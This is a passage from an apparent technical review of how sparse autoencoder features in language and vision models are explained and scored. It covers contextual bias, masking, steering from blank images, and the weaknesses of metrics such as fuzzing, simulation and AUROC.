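The description of an SAE feature can also fit one dataset and fail on another. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a feature that an automatic explainer labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". On a dataset of places, the feature's activation distinguished places in Italy from the rest almost perfectly, with a score of 0.989 where guessing gives 0.5. Perhaps many of the explainer's examples contained Italian surnames.

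However, some features keep their meaning across very different inputs. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text, yet found features that also responded to images of the same concept. They caution that this evidence is very preliminary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that the reconstruction objective doesn't guarantee that a feature will keep its meaning across inputs.

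### Random networks and random SAEs

Researchers have also used random controls to study a separate question, whether an SAE feature is a unit the model uses. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE, then scored the descriptions with fuzzing, the test based on highlighted words. In the larger models, the scores for random networks were similar to those for trained ones. When they replaced each word's input vector with fresh noise each time the word occurred, the scores fell to near chance.

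The likely reason is that a random network still preserves information about which token it received. Its SAE features mostly responded to one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represent more abstract concepts. So the trained networks' features may be meaningful, but a good description score does not prove that training produced them.

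In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They used Gemma 2 2B and tested each feature's description on 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 that did not. Descriptions averaged 0.90 accuracy for ordinary SAEs and 0.88 for SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to random starting points. But the encoders in the second group were trained without this constraint, so training still determined which texts activated each feature.

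SAEs with encoder weights fixed at random values are closer to the BERT experiment, and only about 30 per cent of their features scored above 0.7. Random directions did much worse here than in BERT, probably partly because the descriptions had to distinguish texts that activated a feature, whether strongly or weakly, from other texts, whereas the annotators in the BERT experiment only had to find a pattern in ten top examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also found that SAE features scored consistently better than simpler baselines, even on randomly chosen text.

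Better descriptions of SAE features do not show that the model itself uses those features as units. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one layer of Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent of them. The paper concludes that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up the activations, but not the only possible one.

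## Why do explanations from top images name the animal instead of the background?

Ferrando and colleagues give an example of contextual bias, in which an explainer names something that often appears alongside what a feature responds to. From the top images of one feature in a vision model, the explainer produced the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". When they steered the model with the same feature and had it describe a blank image, it described a dense cluster of thin branches with small, dark berries. If the second description is right, the feature responds to branches, and the top images contained birds only because birds sit on them.

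### How the bias arises

Contextual bias has two sources. Photographs tend to show certain things together, and explainers tend to name the most noticeable of them.

Most of a feature's top images can contain a bird even if birds have no effect on the feature. Suppose a feature responds only to branches, and 80 per cent of the photographs with prominent branches also contain a bird. If the feature's top five images are in effect a random draw from those photographs, the probability that all five contain a bird is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, and the probability that exactly four do is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 41 per cent. So at least four of the five contain a bird 74 per cent of the time.

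More images help only if the explainer accounts for exceptions. With 20 images, the chance that every one contains a bird falls to about 1 per cent, but on average 16 of them still do. Branches appear in all 20, so a careful explainer could rule out birds, but one that accepts a pattern shared by most of the images could not.

When every image contains both a bird and branches, which one the explainer names depends on what it finds salient. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) found that vision-language models' descriptions of a scene depend heavily on the size of the objects in it, whether or not those objects matter to a human viewer. The study suggests that this comes from training on photographs in which the main subject is large and central, but it did not test the cause. Such a model would probably mention a large bird in the middle of a photograph before the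 thin branches around it.

### Can people tell which part of an image matters?

People are also drawn to the eye-catching parts of a picture. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether seeing a feature's top images helps people predict how hiding part of an image will affect the feature's activation. The features were channels of InceptionV1, with activations averaged over positions.

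Participants saw nine reference images for a channel, then two copies of another strongly activating photograph. Each copy had a 90-by-90-pixel square covering part of it. In one copy, the square was placed where it left the channel's activation lowest, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Someone who believed that a channel responded to dogs, when it responded to grass, would tend to wrongly choose the copy with the dog visible and the grass covered.

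Fifty crowd workers took part in each version of the test, and two of the researchers took all five versions as experts. Someone guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Images optimised to excite the channel | 67% | 69% |
| Some of each | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
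| None | 60% | 62% |

Top photographs improved the crowd workers' accuracy by only seven percentage points. Blurring everything except the patch that mattered most did not help them further. A worker who always chose the copy that left the main object most visible would have scored 63 per cent, even though about a third of the photographs had no clear main object and counted as guesses.

Zimmermann and colleagues compared people's choices with those of simple strategies. The closest match was a strategy of keeping visible whatever a model of human gaze predicted people would look at. For participants who saw top photographs, its agreement with their choices was 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This fits the idea that people mistake what is salient for what activates the feature. But many channels may in fact respond to salient things, which would explain why the main-object strategy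 beats guessing.

Accuracy was low partly because some pairs of squares had similar effects on the activation. Participants tended to do better when the effects differed more. Accuracy was close to chance for most channels and much higher for a few, including one that seems to respond to yellow and black.

Some other tests of this kind are easier to pass without understanding the feature. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) criticises a later design in which participants see some images that activate a feature strongly and some that activate it weakly, then choose between two different pictures. If the weakly activating images all show corn and one of the two pictures does too, a participant can reject that picture without knowing what the feature responds to. This shortcut does not work in the occlusion test, where both choices are copies of one photograph.

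### Counting animals in place of backgrounds

Ferrando and colleagues measured contextual bias in SAE features from the image-processing parts of two models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. They first gave each description an overlap score. A segmentation model marks the part of an image that fits the description, and the score is the area this part shares with the feature's active patches, divided by the total area the two cover.

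The researchers then took the 300 features whose overlap scores differed most between steering and top images. Gemma 3 27B sorted the descriptions of these features into "background", "animal" and "other". The table counts the features that got a background description from steering and an animal description from the other method. In the last column, the researchers steered the explainer with the feature while showing it the top images.

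| Model | Display of the top images | Top images alone | Top images with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Heatmap over the whole image | 125 | 116 |
| Gemma 3 | Inactive patches masked | 23 | 12 |
| InternVL3 | Heatmap over the whole image | 125 | 117 |
| InternVL3 | Inactive patches masked | 19 | 13 |

The paper reports 125 cases for both Gemma 3 and InternVL3, but gives this as 47.7 per cent for Gemma 3 and 41.7 per cent for InternVL3. The other percentages in the table fit a total of 300, and 125 out of 300 is 41.7 per cent, so 47.7 is probably a misprint. It would be correct if the count were 143 or the total were 262.

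Ferrando and colleagues selected these 300 features because the methods disagreed on them, so neither percentage is an estimate of how common contextual bias is among all features. The SAE for the middle layer of Gemma 3's image encoder had 7,690 features that were not dead. If the 300 came from that SAE, 125 cases would be 1.6 per cent of those features. The true rate could be higher if there are more cases among the other features, or lower if some of the 125 animal descriptions are correct.

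Steering has a count of zero animal descriptions in the paper because the count includes only cases where steering led to a background description, and a description cannot be in both categories. A fairer comparison would include the opposite error, in which steering leads to an animal description and top images lead to a background description. This error is plausible because Gemma 3 27B described a blank white image as a stylized bird in flight even without steering.

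Sorting each description into a single category also makes some errors look worse than they are. For example, "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" includes the right answer, the branch, but a reader couldn't tell which part of the description is right.

### Masking removes most of the error

Masking reduced the number of cases much more than steering did. Replacing heatmaps with masks reduced it by 82 per cent for Gemma 3 and 85 per cent for InternVL3, while adding steering to the heatmaps reduced it by only 7 and 6 per cent. Steering removed a larger share of cases when the images were already masked, cutting them from 23 to 12 for Gemma 3 and from 19 to 13 for InternVL3.

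The explanations probably name the bird because a heatmap leaves it visible, and the explainer has to work out from the green overlay that the feature is active elsewhere. A mask covers the bird unless the feature is active there. The prompt may also have contributed, since it included instructions to describe the highlighted element while ignoring the green heatmap.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Ferrando and colleagues do not say whether they used the same 300 features for both displays. If they chose the features based on the scores of the heatmap descriptions, they would have selected cases where heatmaps did unusually badly, exaggerating the advantage of masking.

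Masking also has a drawback, because it removes context that can help an explainer recognize what a small patch shows. In another test, Ferrando and colleagues generated pictures from each description and checked whether these activated the feature more than random photographs did. For Gemma 3, descriptions from masked images scored 0.72 and those from heatmaps scored 0.79, where chance is 0.5. For InternVL3, the two scores were almost equal.

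### Does the active patch contain the cause?

Masking works only if the patches where a feature is active contain what activates it. In a vision transformer, the type of model that both encoders use, they may not, because attention lets the activations at each patch take in information from all the other patches.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature they named "Despair" in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. In one picture, the feature was most active on a patch of background floor, so an explainer that saw only that patch would have described a floor. They traced the activation back through the network to estimate how much each patch of the picture had contributed, and found that it came mainly from spilled pills elsewhere. The feature was active only when the picture contained both pills and a frowning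 face.

To check these estimates, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and added patches from the original one at a time. Adding the patches with the largest estimated contributions first restored the feature's activation much better than adding the most active patches first. They also inspected 100 features in each layer by hand and flagged those whose active patches did not match the patches that contributed most. These features were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, where they made up about 14 per cent. The flagging was subjective, but the results suggest that masking is safer for features from earlier layers.

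Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether a feature stays active on the same content when its surroundings change slightly. They cropped each of the feature's top five images twice, shifting the second crop one patch across and one patch down, so nearly all the patches appear in both crops. A feature that responds to fur, for example, should be active on the same fur in both crops.

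They treated the activations in each crop as a distribution over the shared patches and calculated how far, on average, activation would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They divided this distance by the diagonal of the shared area to make scores comparable between models. A score of 0.2 means that activation moved by an average of a fifth of the diagonal when the crop moved by only one patch. Ro and colleagues chose a threshold for each model, between 0.13 and 0.20, based on its distribution of scores. They classified 15 to 32 per cent of features in the final layers of three CLIP models as dependent on context.

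Many of these features were active mainly on a few patches with unusually large activation vectors. Earlier work had found that such patches tend to be in plain background but carry information about the whole image. An explainer could therefore see a piece of sky when the feature reflects the entire scene. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a bird in the middle of the photograph would be in both crops. The feature could depend on the bird and still stay in the same place.

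Some features are active on the background but depend on the animal, so their active patches suggest the wrong explanation. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such features in DINOv2, an image model trained on unlabeled pictures. These "Elsewhere" features are active on the area around an object, such as a rabbit, but not on the object itself. When the researchers masked the rabbit, the feature was no longer active on the background. Elsewhere features were consistently among the three most important for recognizing several classes of animal.

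An Elsewhere feature depends on the animal, so "rabbit" would be a more accurate description than "background". But a masked image of the feature would contain only background, so "background" would get a high overlap score. If Gemma 3 and InternVL3 have similar features, some of the animal descriptions that Ferrando and colleagues counted as errors may have been partly right.

### Separating the bird from the branches

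The way to settle such a case is to use images in which the two candidates occur separately. Three kinds of image are enough to distinguish five possible features:

| The feature responds to | Branches without a bird | A bird without branches | A bird on a branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Birds | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Either one | Active | Active | Active |
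| Only the combination | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| Branches, unless there is a bird | Active | Inactive | Inactive |

Top images of birds on branches are compatible with the first four rows, so telling those rows apart depends mostly on the two images that separate bird from branch. Top images cannot reveal the possibility in the last row, because whatever suppresses the feature will be missing from them.

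In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of suppression is common in image classifiers. For each channel in ResNet-50's last layer before classification, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. The average activation was 0.18 without a patch, 0.16 with a random patch, and 0.03 with a patch from the images that activated the channel least. In the cases they examined, features of similar breeds often suppressed channels that responded to one breed of dog. For example, a Leonberger's features suppressed a channel that was important for recognizing Border Collies.

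When researchers make a contrast image by replacing a bird with a squirrel, they remove one thing and add another, so a change in activation could come from either. Erasing the bird and leaving the branches unchanged is a cleaner test, though the edit may make the image unnatural and affect the activation that way. Hesse and colleagues used random patches to check for this effect.

Suitable photographs are hard to find. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, gave an explainer images that activated an SAE feature together with different kinds of comparison images. Another prompt then asked a model to use the resulting description to predict which new images would activate the feature. With GPT-4.1 as the explainer, the F1 scores were as follows, where guessing gives about 50:

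| Comparison images | Computer-generated faces | Tissue samples | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random images with low activation | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Real images chosen to match except for the feature | 59.7 | 64.1 | 61.8 |
| Generated images that differ in the feature | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

The third row shows the better result from two matching methods for each dataset. Comparing against matched real images worked worse than using no comparison images. Meissen and colleagues take this as a sign that real images differing only in the feature are rare.

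Generated images worked best for faces, where the features were often easy to remove, such as glasses or hats. Even there, the advantage depended on the explainer. With Qwen3-VL, random images scored higher (66.9) than generated ones (64.7). In the other two datasets, features often concerned the whole image, and it is unclear what an image of open water should show once the water is removed. Backgrounds in ordinary photographs pose the same difficulty. Erasing a bird from a branch is a small edit, but removing the branches requires inventing a new setting for the bird.

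An image generator can sometimes show whether a neuron responds to the animal or the background. *DiG-IN* (2023) edits a photograph to raise or lower a chosen neuron's activation while keeping the main object nearly the same. For a neuron linked to the class "fiddler crab", raising the activation added to the sandy background and lowering it removed the sand. The crab barely changed, but the classifier's confidence that it was a fiddler crab changed greatly. Because the neuron's activation guides the edit, nobody has to suspect beforehand that the sand matters.

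## How are explanations scored, and do the scores share the bias?

Researchers score an explanation by using it to predict something about the feature and checking the prediction. They may predict which texts activate the feature, where in an image it is active, or what a model writes when they steer the feature. Most of these tests need examples. If these examples and the ones given to the explainer both come from the top of the activation range, they can contain the same misleading pattern, and a wrong explanation can get a good score.

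### Scores for text

The oldest automatic score for text is simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced along with their explanations of GPT-2 XL. A language model reads the explanation and predicts the feature's activation on every token of some test texts. The score is the correlation between the real activations *a* and the predictions *p* over all tokens *t*:

r = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) ÷ √[Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² × Σₜ (pₜ − p̄)²]

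A perfect score is 1, and an uninformative explanation gets about 0. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so predictions that are all ten times too large don't lower the score. An explanation scores well in simulation if it identifies the right tokens and their relative strengths.

Detection and fuzzing need only yes-or-no answers. Detection uses whole texts, so the explanation only has to identify the right kind of text. Fuzzing uses marked words, so an explanation can score well by identifying the right words, even if it describes little of their context. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each costs about $3,600 by simulation, $676 by fuzzing and $588 by detection.

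The three scores can differ sharply for the same explanation. One explanation in Paulo and colleagues' study described verbs that link a subject to further information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scoring model could match a marked "is" to the description, but only 0.43 on detection, because such verbs occur in all sorts of sentences. Another explanation, about web addresses that contain a query, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because simulation required the model to predict the exact part of the address.

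Other scores test what a feature does to the output. Paulo and colleagues' intervention score compares text that a model writes while steered with text that it writes normally from the same prompt:

S = average over prompts of [log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | normal text)]

Here *z* is the explanation, and *p* is the probability that a scoring model assigns to it given the text. If steering raises that probability from 0.01 to 0.05, for instance, the prompt contributes log 5, or about 1.6.

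Very strong steering can make a model produce the same few words whatever the prompt, which is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal steering strength, defined as

σ = average over prompts of Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) ÷ q(v)]

where p(v) is the probability that the next token is *v* without steering, and q(v) is its probability with steering. This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero if steering changes nothing. At matched strength, features from a trained SAE scored higher than random ones, and real explanations scored higher than randomly assigned ones.

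In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) turn the same idea into a three-way choice. They steer a model with the feature and, separately, with each of two other features chosen at random, generating 12 short texts per feature from three open-ended prompts at four matched strengths. GPT-4o mini then reads the explanation and picks the set of texts that fits it, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

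The random alternatives make this test easier. An explanation that gets only the general subject right may pick out the correct set, but it might fail if the alternatives came from closely related features. Output-based scores can also favour explanations derived from the feature's effects on the output, just as scores based on top examples can favour explanations derived from other top examples.

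### Scores for images

Ferrando and colleagues use four scores for vision features:

| Score | Images used | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | The five test images with the highest activation | Patches that are both active and covered by the explanation, divided by patches that are either |
| CLIP similarity | The same five images, masked to show the active region | Similarity between CLIP's vectors for the explanation and the image |
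| Synthetic activation | Images generated from the explanation | Average activation of the feature |
| AUROC | The generated images and an equal number of random test images | Probability that a generated image activates the feature more than a random one |

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every generated image scores higher than every random one. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of test for explanations of vision neurons, and recent work such as *LINE* (2026) still uses it.

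### Testing top examples with more top examples

Ferrando and colleagues take the images for the overlap and CLIP scores from a separate test set, so an explainer gets no credit for details peculiar to the five images it was given. This doesn't remove contextual bias, because the test images are also top-activating images. For a branch feature, they will contain about as many birds as the original five.

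Whether the overlap score reveals the error depends on where things are in the picture. Suppose a bird covers 40 patches, branches cover another 60, and the feature is active on 50 of the branch patches. The explanation "branches" scores 50 ÷ 60, or 0.83, and "bird" scores 0. If the segmentation model marks both the bird and the branches for "a bird on a branch", the score is 50 ÷ 100, or 0.5, so naming the bird can lower the score. But if the feature responds to feathers, "bird" and "feathers" cover nearly the same patches and get nearly the same score, which makes the overlap score much less useful for telling a texture from the object that has it.

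Top images also cannot show that an explanation is too broad. If a feature responds only to white birds, all the birds in its top images will be white, and "bird" will fit them just as well as "white bird". The CLIP score has the same limitation. Its average also varied little, from 0.186 to 0.199, across all the methods that Ferrando and colleagues tried.

Human evaluation has the same bias if the judges see only top images. Kopf and colleagues criticize studies in which researchers compare an automatic explanation with people's descriptions of a neuron's top images. This comparison measures whether the explanation fits the top images, which may not represent the neuron's behaviour as a whole.

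For text, researchers usually run simulation on a mixture of top and random examples. The random texts should expose explanations that are too broad, but they rarely do so for rare features. Suppose a feature is active on 100 texts out of 100,000, and its explanation fits those 100 and another 100 on which the feature is inactive. Over the whole dataset, the explanation's predictions have a correlation of 0.71 with the feature. If researchers instead score the explanation on 25 of the active texts and 25 random texts, there is a 97.5 per cent chance that the random texts include none of the 100 it wrongly fits, and it then usually gets a perfect score.

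Detection has the same weakness when the inactive texts are random. Paulo and colleagues point out that most SAE features are active on less than 0.1 per cent of the data. If a feature responds to a word only in certain contexts, a random sample of inactive texts is unlikely to contain the word, so the test cannot show that the context matters. They suggest using texts that activate similar features instead. Pairs of images that differ in only one respect would serve the same purpose in vision.

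Purely random sampling is not practical either. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on 0.01 per cent of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no active token, which leaves no activating examples to test the explanation on. Researchers therefore have to add activating examples, and they need a way to do so without selecting only the strongest.

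### Do generated inputs avoid the problem?

Testing a feature on images or text generated from its explanation can expose errors that its top examples hide, because the generated inputs do not come from those examples. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labelled "web development instructions" on Neuronpedia. Texts generated from that label did not activate the feature at all. The feature responded to material about the programming language Dart, and texts generated from a label naming Dart activated it strongly.

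*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar case. A feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was "belt". This description scored well on natural texts, since any text with the expression contains the word "belt". It scored badly when a language model wrote new texts from it, presumably because these were about ordinary belts.

Generated inputs are much worse at revealing that an explanation is too narrow. For example, one InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Generated pictures of cat faces would probably activate it more than nearly all random photographs, so the explanation "cat faces" would get an AUROC close to 1. Cars would lower the score only if they were among the random photographs, and even then only slightly.

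Contextual bias can also go undetected, because the generator may reproduce the context. Pictures generated from "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" should contain branches, so they should activate a branch feature whether or not the bird contributes. Even the explanation "bird" could score well. In a made-up example, suppose 70 per cent of generated birds come with a branch, 5 per cent of random photographs contain one, and the feature responds only to branches. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is about 0.83. This argument is an inference from how the score works, not an experimental finding. A generator asked for branches may also add a bird, and so give a good score to "branch" as an explanation of a bird feature.

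Ferrando and colleagues' averages are consistent with this concern. Explanations from heatmaps named an animal instead of the background more often than explanations from masked images did, but scored at least as well on AUROC. Only their overlap scores were lower, at 0.198 against 0.211 for Gemma 3 and 0.201 against 0.224 for InternVL3. This evidence is indirect because the averages include many features without the bias, and heatmaps preserve context that may have improved other explanations.

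Using generated images may also lower the scores of correct explanations of low-level features. Kopf and colleagues found that MILAN, which often produces phrases such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", had average AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.65. They suggest that image generators handle such phrases poorly, which would lower the score even when the phrase is right. They also argue that an explanation should be understandable enough to illustrate. But many people could recognize a white area or a blurred edge in a photograph, even if a generator prompted with those words would tend to draw an object.

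### Tests on features with a known meaning

A score should be higher for correct explanations than for wrong ones, and researchers can check this on features whose meaning they already know. They usually use an image classifier's output neurons, each of which represents a named class. Kopf and colleagues tested 50 of these neurons in each of four classifiers. The correct class names had average AUROCs of 0.98 or 0.99, while randomly chosen names averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. The score therefore easily separates correct explanations from random ones, but this test doesn't show whether it can separate correct explanations from nearly correct ones.

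Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, made the explanations wrong in more specific ways. They started from a list of the inputs that contain the correct concept. They removed about half of these at random to imitate an overly narrow explanation. To imitate an overly broad one, they added random inputs to the original list until it was about twice as long. They then counted how often each change lowered the score by more than 0.001, a very lenient standard.

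In a separate test, the researchers scored every neuron-concept pair and measured how well the scores ranked correct pairs above incorrect ones. A perfect ranking gets 1, and guessing gets about 0.

| Measure | Detects a narrow explanation | Detects a broad explanation | Ranks correct pairs higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top inputs that fit the explanation | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
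| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| AUROC, as used with generated images | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 |
| Overlap over all inputs | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation over all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on active and inactive inputs, which is essentially what detection measures when it uses equal numbers of each. As the table shows, measures based on top inputs tend to fail to penalize explanations that are too broad, while the AUROC used with generated images tends to fail to penalize those that are too narrow. Correlation fell from best to worst in the table when Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the full dataset with top and random inputs. Overlap did well in the table, but they calculated it over all inputs, whereas Ferrando and colleagues use only the top five test images.

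Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of test as one remedy. Generated inputs can show how often the feature is active when the explanation applies, and natural inputs can show how often the explanation applies when the feature is active. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* did this and found rather low combined scores for explanations that had done very well on simulation with top-activating and random text.

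Puri and colleagues likewise use several scores, including how well a description does on generated texts and purity, which falls when unrelated natural texts also activate the feature strongly. They applied both to published descriptions of neurons in a Llama model. The 10% of descriptions with the highest simulation scores did only slightly better than average on generated texts and had below-average purity. Selecting explanations by simulation score alone would therefore have favoured less specific features.

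However, output neurons are a limited test. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) notes that comparing explanations with class labels cannot assess explanations of neurons even one layer earlier. ImageNet's class names are also mostly objects and animals, so testing with them provides little evidence about scores for textures or edges. The tests also do not measure contextual bias directly, because they add or remove random inputs rather than score explanations that name something that usually accompanies the right concept.

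### Agreement with human ratings

Paulo and colleagues compared automatic scores with human judgements of 81 explanations. People rated how well an explanation fitted a text on a four-point scale, from unrelated to an accurate description of the active tokens. They rated 700 texts in total, with at least five for each explanation. The table shows the rank correlation between the average human rating and each score. The embedding score measures the similarity between text and explanation, and the surprisal score measures whether the explanation makes the text easier to predict.

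| Score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

The order of the top three is uncertain because there were only 81 explanations. Rough 95 per cent intervals are 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.43 to 0.73 for simulation. The human ratings are also an imperfect standard, because the highest point on the scale refers to active tokens, which suggests that people mostly judged texts that activated the feature. If so, they had little chance to notice when an explanation also covered many texts that didn't activate it.

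*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested whether scores are repeatable, and fuzzing did badly. The study measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features, where 1 means all of it and anything below 0.5 is poor. When only the wording of the explanation changed, fuzzing got 0.24 in one model and 0.27 in another, while detection got 0.82 and 0.93. When the researchers drew a new random sample of activating texts, no scoring method got above 0.35 in either model. Average scores were much more stable, so scores from one small sample are better evidence about a large set of explanations than about any single explanation.

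### High scores without the explanation

A scorer can pass some tests without reading the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia. Texts that did not activate the feature averaged 3.6 marked words, and texts that did averaged 1.9. A rule that only counted marked words, given the number marked in the inactive texts, had a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language models that had read the explanations averaged 0.838.

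When Chen gave both kinds of text the same pattern of marks, the counting rule did no better than chance, but the score from a Llama model hardly changed, so the language models may not have been counting marks. Chen concludes that the level of a score on such data reveals little about the explanation, though published rankings of features or SAEs are not necessarily wrong.

Simulation on top and random texts has a similar weakness. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen replaced the prediction for each token with the true average activation of its whole text. These averages gave a mean correlation of 0.288, although they didn't show which words in a text activated the neuron. GPT-4's predictions from the explanations averaged 0.160. An explanation can therefore get a positive score by describing the subject of the top texts without identifying what in them activates the neuron.

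Chen recommends reporting the best score possible without the explanation alongside the actual score, and repeating the test with explanations shuffled among features. On new texts cut so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere, a commercial model called Jev had an average correlation of 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so its score clearly depended on the explanation. But a shuffled explanation usually names something unrelated, so "bird" would probably outscore it even for a feature that responds to branches. Detecting contextual bias would require a control explanation that names something else in the same top examples.

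## How does steering a vision model produce an explanation, and how good is it?

Ferrando and colleagues have a model describe each feature from a blank white image, so that it cannot confuse the branches in a photograph with the bird sitting on them. They steer the model by switching the feature on in the part that processes images, then prompt the part that handles language to describe what the image shows. On average, these descriptions score somewhat lower than descriptions from top-activating images. Steering the model while it processes the top-activating images works better than either method alone on most scores.

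### From a blank image to a description

Researchers had already intervened on SAE features in vision models, but mainly to test descriptions they had formed in other ways. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) identified features for bird markings from the images that activated them, then changed those features to check whether the model's species prediction changed as expected. Ferrando and colleagues instead use the intervention to produce the description.

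The method needs a vision-language model, which connects an image encoder to a language model. In Google's Gemma 3, the encoder divides an 896-by-896-pixel image into 4,096 patches and computes an activation vector for each. The model then averages the vectors of neighbouring patches to get 256 vectors and converts these into the form that the language model uses for words (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026).

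To describe a feature by steering:

1. Train an SAE on one layer of the encoder.
2. Feed the encoder a blank white image.
3. At the SAE's layer, add a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the activation vector at every position.
4. Let the rest of the encoder and the language model run as usual.
5. Ask the language model to describe what the image highlights.

The third step, for feature *i*, is

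**x**ₚ′ = **x**ₚ + α **d**ᵢ for every position *p*

Here **x**ₚ is the activation vector that the white image produces at position *p*, **d**ᵢ is the decoder direction and α is the strength. The image and the prompt are the same for every feature, so differences between the descriptions come from the directions or from any randomness in text generation.

The strength of the intervention matters because a weak one leaves the model describing a white image, while a very strong one can displace everything else in the output. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) gave LLaVA, another vision-language model, a white image and asked for a short love poem while increasing the activation of a feature for pencils. At first the poem was about love and mentioned the colour white. It then took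 on attributes of pencils, and finally it was only about pencils. In a larger test they set every feature they tried to the same activation, 100, which is simple but can be too weak for some features and too strong for others.

Ferrando and colleagues tell the model in their prompt that the image highlights an element, which could be anything from a low-level visual feature to an abstract concept. They instruct it to describe the element in one clear sentence, as a concept if it is abstract and by its visual patterns otherwise, and to prefer a general interpretation. The answer must begin with "The highlighted element in the image is a". The prompts for top images are nearly the same but add an instruction to ignore the mask or heatmap, so the wording is unlikely to explain much of the difference between the methods.

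They applied the method to a middle and a later layer of Gemma 3's encoder and to the middle layer of InternVL3-14B's.

### How much computation does steering save?

Steering doesn't require a search for top images. Ferrando and colleagues estimate the compute needed to run a model as 2 × parameters × tokens. Using top images requires running the whole dataset through the model once, then running the explainer on the *k* top images for each feature. Steering only requires running the explainer on one blank image per feature.

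Their formulas estimate the compute for scanning the dataset from the size of the whole vision-language model, although finding top images requires only the encoder. They also count 4,096 tokens per image throughout, although the language model receives only 256. To correct for both, a rough recalculation can assume that the encoder has 417 million parameters, the language model has 27 billion, the dataset has 15,000 images, the explainer receives five images per feature, and the prompt and answer together take 200 tokens.

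| Step | Operations (trillions) |
|---|---|
| Scanning the dataset, once | 51,000 |
| Describing one feature from five top images | 97 |
| Describing one feature by steering | 28 |

For a single feature, steering takes about 1,800 times less compute than using top images, because scanning for those images takes up nearly all the compute of that method. For all 7,690 live features in the middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder, steering takes only about 3.7 times less. The scan is then about 6 per cent of the compute for the top-image method, and most of the saving comes from showing the explainer one image instead of five.

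Both methods also need an SAE. Ferrando and colleagues trained theirs on 1.28 million images, about 85 times as many as in this example. Training took around six hours on one GPU for each Gemma 3 SAE. Checking the descriptions with the overlap score still requires finding top images. Steering is therefore most useful for getting a quick description of a few features, or when no suitable dataset is available.

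### Scores compared with top images

In the middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder, descriptions from steering and from masked top images had the same average overlap (0.211) with the feature's active patches. Steering did worse on AUROC, the probability that a picture generated from the description activates the feature more than a random photograph does. The table gives AUROC for both layers and the other three scores for the later layer. The last two rows show results for the hybrid method, which steers the model while showing it the top images.

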